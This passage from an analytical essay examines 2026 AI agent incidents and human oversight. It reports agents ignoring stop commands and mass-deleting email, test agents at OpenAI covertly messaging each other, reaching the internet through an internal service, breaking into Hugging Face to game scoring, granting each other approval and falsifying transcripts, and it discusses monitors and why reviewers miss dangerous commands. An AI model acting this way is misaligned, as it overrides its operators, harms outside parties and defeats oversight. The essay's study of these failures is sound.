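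Two incidents at Meta followed in early 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety there, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued while she told it to stop from her phone, so she had to shut the program down herself. According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped her instruction. Yue called it a rookie mistake. She had become overconfident after the same arrangement worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

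About a month later, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. Futurism reports that the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it gave other engineers access to sensitive company and user data for almost two hours. Meta put the incident in its second most severe category. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have checked it.

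None of these incidents killed or injured anyone, and none is known to have caused a large financial loss or lasting damage. Few people doubted that agents do some harm, and these incidents confirm it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious case began during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that it applies to its public products. Each agent worked on an isolated computer with no direct internet access, but it could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet.

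According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had been misusing this service since May to leave each other messages and get online. An internal team saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the service. Security staff closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. The people running the response did not realise that agents had been communicating. By 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and to get online, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

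Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. Detection (*d*) took OpenAI more than a week, while most of the harm (*h*) was done in about two days, so the condition for harm, *d* + *r* > *h*, was met.

Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which the designers of ExploitGym had included by mistake.

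Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as early news reports had said. The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. The break-in was reward hacking, but it gained the agents nothing because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

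The known damage was limited. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* notes that, by Hugging Face's account, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with such tests, and that the company found no changes to its public models or software. The agents had nevertheless gained administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's systems, which was enough to do much more damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The damage apparently stayed small because of what the agents were looking for. The case is therefore better evidence about larger disasters than most minor mishaps are.

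On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests going back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

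One way to compare these cases is to ask separately whether the harm would have happened without the human error, and whether it would have happened if the agent had taken only steps that someone had approved.

| Case | Main human error | Harm without the human error? | Harm without unapproved steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent could alter live data while building the application | No | No |
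| Amazon | Broad permissions and no second approval | Probably not, though a reviewer might have passed the change | Probably not, though Amazon says an engineer could have made the same mistake |
| OpenClaw | The agent could delete email when it needed only to read it | No | No |
| Meta | An employee acted on the answer without checking it | Probably not | Not settled: the engineer might have approved the wrong answer |
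| Hugging Face | The tests had an indirect link to the internet, and nobody was monitoring them | No, with full isolation; not settled for monitoring alone | No |
| Anthropic | Misconfigured tests | Probably not | Not settled: in a misconfigured test, a real organisation can look like a permitted target |

In the Replit, OpenClaw and Hugging Face cases, the harm required both the human error and the agent's choice. Asking what percentage each contributed makes no more sense than asking how much each key contributed to opening a bank vault that needs two. When Amazon says that the cause was access control and not autonomy, it gives a reasonable answer to whether the harm required a human error, but treats it as an answer to whether the harm required the agent's choice.

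However, it is easy to get a "no" from this test. These incidents became news because an agent did something unexpected, and with hindsight somebody can nearly always name a precaution that would have helped. So it is also worth asking whether the harm would have happened some other way without the error.

Removing OpenClaw's permission to delete email would have been enough to prevent that incident, since there is no sign that the agent would have tried to get around the restriction. A change of permissions would probably have been enough for Kiro too. At OpenAI, security staff corrected one of the errors at the beginning of July by closing a route and rebuilding the service, but the agents found other routes within days. Closing one gap is enough to stop a careless agent, but a persistent one may find another. Cutting the tests off from the internet altogether would have removed every route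 of this kind.

The agents could also have behaved differently. Some of those that found the message board declined to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during this test when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been about seven instead of 700. Those seven might have failed, since the 700 relied heavily on each other's discoveries, but one successful agent would have been enough to cause harm.

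### Two readings of the Hugging Face case

Many security specialists attribute the cyberattack to human failure. In Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian report based on TechCrunch interviews, the researcher Martin Boone says that an isolated test should have no physical connection to the internet, and Jake Williams calls the incident a huge failure of control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor at OpenAI, objects to the word "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she blames "faulty reward functions" and says that few people understand the limits of isolated test environments.

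According to Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a September 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also called the incident mainly a human failure. Townhall, a conservative news site, writes that OpenAI's engineers recognised that a model was exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. OpenAI's account does not support this. OpenAI says that one team noticed suspicious activity in May and that the people who dealt with the July outage failed to understand its significance, which is a failure of communication rather than a decision to let an attack continue.

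On the other reading, OpenAI lost control of a system that pursued its goal by means nobody had authorised. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers consider it the first real case of something researchers had long feared. The best evidence for this reading is the agents' own records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task, and one wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, is therefore only partly right when he says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs a company that tests AI models for deception, replies in the same article that hacking another firm was clearly not an acceptable way to do so.

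The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes a middle position in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He found the hack worrying but took comfort in the fact that the system had followed a goal it was given and set no high-level goal of its own. OpenAI had published only a brief first account when he wrote this, and has since reported that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Their aims had drifted further from the assignment than Marcus knew, although everything they did still came from trying to pass a test.

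The two readings are compatible, because one explains why the agents could reach Hugging Face and the other why they tried. Their supporters mainly disagree about what will happen next. If the incident was a failure of containment, better containment should prevent a repeat. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that developers had long expected such an incident and that the best of them still do not know how to prevent one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not be enough as agents become more capable.

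The main evidence for optimism comes from OpenAI. It had software that monitors agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is ample time to stop a test. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had already missed the importance of what they saw in May. The human-failure reading therefore explains well how OpenAI could have prevented this attack, but it gives much less reason to expect that people would stop a more capable agent, which might find a way out faster or recognise that its reasoning was being monitored.

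The Foundation for American Innovation called the incident a normal accident. Impossible tasks, a shared software service and a wrong belief about scoring did combine in a way nobody had foreseen. But leaving the tests unmonitored was a large, avoidable mistake, so Perrow would probably not have called the incident a normal accident.

### Where should the search for causes stop?

Whether an accident counts as human error depends on how far back an investigator goes. Someone could explain the attack on Hugging Face in any of these ways:

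1. The agents wanted to know how the test was scored.
2. Engineers had given them a service with a connection to the internet.
3. Nobody was monitoring the tests, and the warning from May had not reached the right people.
4. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded agents for probing the systems around them.
5. The designers of ExploitGym had included impossible tasks.

An investigator who stops at the first explanation will blame the machine, and one who stops at the second or third will blame engineers or managers. The fourth explains the agents' behaviour by something people did, and the fifth brings in people outside OpenAI. Hugging Face, the target of the attack, also had weaknesses. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had since changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within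 minutes "any day of the week".

People build every machine, so every accident can be traced back to a human decision. "It was human error" is then true of every possible accident, even one in which an agent deceives and outwits careful operators. Samuel's reply to Wiener had this problem. The rival thesis, that harm depends mainly on deployment and oversight, also requires that somebody could realistically have prevented the harm by deciding differently.

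The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause that they know how to fix. Amazon stopped at an engineer's permissions. It could have gone a step further back, to its practice of letting agents inherit those permissions. A still earlier factor, according to Huang, was a target the company set weeks before the outage for engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. An engineer under that pressure has less reason to do a risky job by hand.

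Tracing causes further back does not always help. Companies' desire to make money lies behind all of these cases, but nobody can quickly change that. How far back investigators should go depends on their purpose. To prevent a repeat, they should look for the change that would block the widest range of similar accidents, which at Amazon was probably the rule about permissions. To decide who deserves blame, they should look for someone who knew about the danger and had the power to act. That person may not be the one who can make the change, and in some cases nobody had both the knowledge and the power.

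### Who takes the blame?

One common answer is to blame the nearest human operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on the operators.

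The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona had a similar aftermath. Investigators faulted both Uber and its employee, but prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. A year later prosecutors charged the employee behind the wheel with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court gave her three years' probation. The idea of a moral crumple zone can apply even to an operator who is partly at fault, as she was, if her share of the blame is out of proportion to her control.

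Amazon's explanation fits this pattern fairly well. Amazon attributed the outage to one engineer's permissions, although that engineer may not have chosen them and the company had not required a second approval. Meta's explanation fits less well, because the employee who followed the bad advice knew it came from a bot, apparently had time to check it, and made the change himself. At OpenAI, the blame has fallen publicly on the company as a whole rather than on any individual.

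People can also blame the machine. Saying that an agent "went rogue" makes the managers who left a test unmonitored look like victims of something uncontrollable. This is part of Khlaaf's objection. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she calls the story of machines going rogue a distraction from the real problem.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the possibility that nobody is to blame. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that if a machine keeps learning from experience, neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do. The machine cannot be blamed either, because it is not a moral agent. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and argued that society must either stop using such machines or accept that it cannot justly blame anyone for some of the harm they cause.

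His argument sets the standard of prediction too high, because people can be responsible for failing to prevent an incident without having foreseen its details. A tiger's keeper can predict that a loose tiger is dangerous without knowing whom it will bite or when. The danger in the Hugging Face case was predictable in the same way. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that earlier tests had already led experts to expect that models without safeguards could carry out such an attack. By July, OpenAI also had evidence of what the models were inclined to do, not just what they could do, because some of its staff had seen agents getting online without permission.

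Matthias's gap is more plausible in a case like Yue's. She gave a clear instruction, and the developers of OpenClaw presumably did not intend their agent to lose it. Yue could have withheld permission to delete, and the developers could have made such instructions permanent, but neither seems to deserve much blame. If the agent had destroyed something valuable, a court could still make somebody pay, since the law sometimes imposes liability without fault. That would compensate the victim without settling who, if anyone, had acted wrongly.

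### People authorise tasks, agents choose operations

Responsibility is also hard to assign because the person who gives an agent a job rarely decides how the agent does it. Huang distinguishes three levels: people authorise tasks, such as building a database; agents choose operations, such as running a particular command; and harm appears in the outcomes, such as the loss of 1,206 records. Amazon's engineers authorised Kiro to help with a change, but Huang argues that nobody authorised it to judge that deleting the whole environment was the right way to make that change.

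Approving every operation does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose the billing agent asks the office manager whether it may export her list of suppliers, then whether it may clear the old list, and then import the corrected one. Each request is sensible, but if the export contained only the first 100 of her 300 suppliers, she has approved the loss of the other 200. Huang imagines a log that lists 47 approvals but nothing about where they lead.

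Long tasks make this worse, because the situation changes along the way. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineer Daniel Alabi argues that OpenAI relied too much on a judgement it had made at the start of the test. He thinks operators should reassess the risk whenever an agent gains a new ability or tool. At about the same time, OpenAI announced that it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that this kind of oversight should be standard.

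Huang discusses a stricter remedy from Google DeepMind: give an agent a task only if somebody can automatically verify the outcome. Under this rule, any less specific instruction is permission to act, not a delegated task. The rule suits well-defined jobs like recovering £84, but it would rule out much of what people want agents to do. It would also rule out most instructions managers give employees, who are expected to ask when they are unsure and to know without being told that they may not break into another company.

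Huang's account fits some of the incidents better than others. Lemkin and Yue authorised a task but also stated which operations they did not want. Nothing in the software enforced those instructions. If the agents had lacked permission for the unwanted operations, they could not have carried them out, even if the instructions had dropped out of their memory. The difference between asking for a limit and enforcing one therefore explains these two cases better than the difference between tasks and operations.

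At OpenAI, some agents accepted authorisation from each other. One reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. No person had given approval, and the second agent had no authority to give it. A firm that lets several agents work together therefore needs to decide whose approval counts, as well as which actions need approval.

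### What incident reports leave out

Most of what is known about these cases comes from companies with an interest in how people understand them. Amazon, which sells agents, benefits if the public blames a user's settings. Companies that sell powerful AI may also benefit from stories about how powerful it is, and Marcus mentions a software engineer who thought OpenAI's first account read like marketing. Admissions that embarrass a company are more credible, such as OpenAI's statement that its monitors were off and its staff had missed warnings for weeks.

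OpenAI also had no legal duty to disclose the incident. Booth explains that the laws in California and New York require reporting only for incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that this went beyond what the company had described, though there was no evidence of a breach at that time. It adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

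Independent investigators also face limits. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues examined and could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, even though they call those agents often unreliable. They also acknowledge considering, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Some of the evidence was itself unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

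Publicity further skews the record towards dramatic incidents, such as those Lemkin and Yue described online. An agent that enters the wrong date in a hundred invoices will not make the news, even if the errors do more damage than an emptied inbox. Some firms could not report much even if they wanted to. Huang cites an estimate that nearly 80% of organisations using autonomous AI cannot trace in real time what it is doing.

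Above all, nobody has published how many tasks AI agents complete without incident. According to Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Axios reported in late September that there had been at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of them not known to have caused any harm. Suppose there were 20,000. That would be one incident in every 100 tasks if agents had carried out two million tasks, but one in a million if they had carried out 20 billion. The total also doesn't show whether agents are becoming more dangerous, because use is growing and companies are searching their records harder than before.

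A fair comparison would also need a count of what people do wrong. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. It is one of the few companies that could check, because it employs thousands of engineers who make similar changes with and without agents, but it has not published the figures. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases. Researchers would then learn much more about the causes. To estimate how often agents do harm, companies would also have to log the tasks on which nothing went wrong.

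## Can people supervise systems that act for themselves?

In several of these incidents, somebody could have noticed the problem before the worst harm occurred. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity about six weeks before the break-in, and Summer Yue watched her email disappear while she told the agent to stop. According to the rival thesis, good oversight can make up for the errors of machines and the people who build them. But supervisors make errors too, so whether the thesis is right depends on how many harmful actions they catch and what happens when they miss one.

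### What a supervisor needs

To prevent harm, a supervisor must be able to see what the agent is doing and know enough to judge whether it is wrong. She also needs time to act before the damage is permanent, and the power to stop the agent or reverse what it did.

The operators at Three Mile Island could not see that the valve was open. The OpenAI staff who dealt with the July outage saw its effects but did not know that agents had been communicating. Uber's driver had 1.2 seconds to react after the software detected the emergency. Yue could see and understand what was happening, but her messages had no effect on the agent.

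Supervision fails if any of these four conditions is missing. If each holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four hold only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In practice they often fail together, because an agent that works very fast is both harder to follow and harder to stop in time.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation tends to undermine these conditions. She was writing mainly about computer-controlled industrial plants. Designers automated these plants because they thought people were unreliable, but they left people the jobs that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when the automation failed.

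Operators who once ran a process well become clumsy at it if they only watch, yet they must take over just when it is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too, so in the billing example, an office manager who has not handled a dispute herself for two years may forget that the warehouse has its own internet line. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never learn them.

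A person who takes over also needs to know what has just happened. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has no time to prepare this way.

Supervisors also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments from the 1940s and 1950s which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect such events, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

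These problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because the operator gets less practice and has less reason to expect trouble. If the machine also makes better decisions than the operator, she cannot check each one properly and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when people had installed the computer because their own judgement was not good enough.

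Good automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. AI agents often hide their failures, because they try another approach when one fails. The manager sees that the refund has arrived, but may not learn that the agent changed three account settings to get it.

Bainbridge's remedies included giving operators some hands-on work in every shift, training them on simulators, and shutting the process down automatically wherever that was simple and cheap. If a failure would develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also suspected that the most successful automation might need the most investment in training, which could reduce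 the savings for a firm that bought an agent to cut staff costs.

Her paper draws on a few studies and does not measure how large these effects are. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to look for places where the ironies persisted. Flying became much safer as aircraft became more automated, which is some evidence that people can manage these ironies. But airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, unlike most people who supervise office agents.

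### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or action without checking it adequately. It causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, when they follow its bad advice.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people catch a computer's mistakes in a simulated flying task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When it failed to flag an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants who watched the instruments without a computer. Many also followed the computer's wrong recommendations, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted those recommendations.

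A much more recent experiment tested people supervising a coding agent. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved.

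Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, as Bainbridge's argument would lead us to expect. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the check missed. This is evidence against the common idea that a person provides a second line of defence, at least when that person is approving a long series of routine requests.

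The experiment may underestimate people, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most requests for approval with its own automated check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's article, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests wear people out. But he notes that the check missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

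Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of requests in ordinary use. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent sometimes presents before it starts work. They may often do so because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger, but they are clearly reading the plans.

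These figures also change the result of the off-switch game, in which the billing agent gained the firm 4 on average by acting alone and 8 by deferring to a manager who was always right. Suppose the manager approves every good dispute but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones. Deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 20, or about 4.5. The agent still has a reason to ask, but asking gains the firm only about 0.5 more than acting alone, compared with 4 more if the manager were always right.

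### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. To compare different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results. A positive number means the combination did better.

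| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, in all experiments | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together did worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When the same design was used for identifying birds, with an equally accurate AI, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

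If that is right, supervisors will become less useful as agents improve, unless they keep some knowledge that the agents lack. Showing supervisors the AI's reasons or confidence may not help, since neither made a significant difference on average.

However, these experiments mostly measured accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. A supervisor who wrongly overrules an agent four times and once stops it from deleting a company's records lowers accuracy but is still worth having. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving advice, which is different from watching an agent carry out a long task. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the AI systems tested are now several years old.

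Vaccaro and her co-authors think that people and machines might do better if each handled only the parts of a task that suited them. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their results were positive on average but too uncertain to confirm this. In the billing example, the manager is unlikely to add up 500 invoices more accurately than the agent, but she may know that the firm has just opened a warehouse. It would make sense for the agent to do the arithmetic itself and ask her about the warehouse.

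### How people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code before the company changed its default settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

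Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users approve each step, while experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but users mostly interrupt for reasons other than safety. In 32% of cases, they wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would require more interruptions anyway. The figures show that many users remain involved, but not that they catch dangerous actions.

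Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so supervision was less common where mistakes were probably harder to spot. Overall, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to make these judgements, and the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower.

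### How much gets past a reviewer?

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones. If *N* is the number of actions, *p* the share that are harmful and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number that get through is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) = 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 a day.

The company then expands to 100,000 actions a day with the same reviewer. She is now so busy that she catches only half of the harmful actions, and 50 get through every day. The agents do ten times as much work and fifty times as much harm, although they are no more likely to make a mistake.

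Even the starting figure is optimistic. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer would have less than three seconds for each of the 10,000 actions. If she did no better than Anthropic's testers, she would miss eight or nine of the ten harmful actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* acknowledges that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when agents work for hours or several run at once.

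The company could change any of the three quantities:

| At 100,000 actions a day | Harmful actions attempted | Share caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Hire nine more reviewers | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Remove permissions behind 80% of the harmful actions | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Do both | 20 | 90% | 2 |

Hiring ten times as many reviewers does not bring the total back to one, because there are also ten times as many harmful actions. Removing permissions reduces the total as much as hiring nine more reviewers would, and it does not depend on anyone staying attentive. The company could also make mistakes easier to undo. If staff can reverse 90% of the harmful actions that get through, the rate in the last row falls to one permanent harm every five days.

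The reviewer could instead check only the actions that nobody can undo. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, she would have 800 a day to check and 36 seconds for each. Suppose these are no more likely to be harmful than the others and she again catches 90% of the harmful ones. One harmful irreversible action would then get through about every 12 days. But about 99 harmful reversible actions would go ahead unchecked each day, and somebody would have to notice and reverse them in time. The company would also have to identify correctly which actions are irreversible.

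None of these changes brings the number to zero, because a company can rarely make every harmful action impossible and still have a useful agent.

### Safeguards that do not need constant attention

A safeguard that people set up beforehand has an advantage over a reviewer, because they can test it before anyone relies on it. But a badly configured safeguard may miss the same harmful action every time until somebody corrects it, whereas a tired reviewer misses some harmful actions and catches others.

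Narrow permissions prevent an agent from doing things its task does not require. If the billing agent can read bank statements but not make payments, it cannot empty the account by misunderstanding an instruction. Narrow permissions would have prevented the losses at Replit and probably the outage caused by Kiro. Willison also favours them because they limit the damage even when an outsider has misled the agent.

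People often make permissions too broad to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's August article reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written their own rule to approve certain commands in advance, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off, although Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns users to do this only in isolated environments.

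Agents can get permissions wrong too. An employee at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to grant full administrative control, but the automated check caught the mismatch. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak those files, even if each permission seemed reasonable to the person who granted it.

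Making actions reversible gives people longer to discover a mistake, as the three-day hold on payments did. An agent can also archive email instead of deleting it. Such measures fail if nobody looks in time, or if the agent can delete the backup along with the original. A firm may also not discover that its backups are incomplete until it tries to restore them. Some actions only look reversible. If an agent mistakenly sends a customer a confidential price, the firm can send a correction, but the customer will still have seen the price.

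In a staged release, a company tries an agent on a small share of its work and expands only if the results are good. A flaw that would have affected every customer then harms only a few. The first stage must be large enough to reveal rare flaws, which a short trial can miss. The early tasks must resemble the later ones, unlike Yue's small test inbox. If the developer replaces the model after the trial, the company must repeat at least part of it.

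Some steps are too dangerous to leave to one person, so a company can require a second approval. This protects against one person's slip or hasty decision, but not if the second reviewer agrees on the assumption that the first has checked. Second approvals work best when they are rare and the request shows reviewers what the step will do. The request to clear the old supplier list, for example, should have shown that the new list was 200 names short. The company must also choose the right steps to cover, because a second approval for payments doesn't stop an agent from disputing a legitimate payment.

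Logs help people find the cause of a mistake, repair the damage and stop it from happening again, though they do not prevent the first mistake. They can also reveal a series of small losses that nobody would notice individually. To be useful, a log must record enough detail, and the agent must not be able to edit it. People must also read it regularly, because even a complete log, if opened only after a disaster, shortens the repair time *r* but not the detection time *d*.

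Combining these safeguards usually reduces harm further, but one mistake may undermine all of them. If an administrator wrongly believes that a database contains only test data, she may give the agent permission to delete it, leave it out of the backups and exempt it from second approval. Having a colleague independently decide what to back up would help more than adding a fourth safeguard that she configures herself.

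### What the law requires

Lawmakers have often relied on human oversight without checking whether it works. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stressed officials' freedom to overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people could perform the oversight these policies expected. Research suggested that even training did not remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, and explanations of an algorithm's output could make people trust it too much.

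Green also argued that such policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could go ahead.

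Most of the systems Green had in mind advise officials about people, so his evidence does not transfer directly to agents that write code or pay bills. His argument is strong against the belief that a person's presence is enough, but it does not show that oversight can never work. His own proposal assumes that agencies could sometimes demonstrate that it does. Yet Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a person involved is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government use of AI.

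Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and scoring people for credit, so the requirement would probably cover an agent that sorts job applications but not one that only disputes internet bills.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that overseers must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements cover what a supervisor needs to see, know and do in more detail than how much time she needs. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection if the bias persists after training. Stopping a system safely can also be difficult, as the Cruise accident showed.

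These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have a separate duty to provide competent human oversight, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

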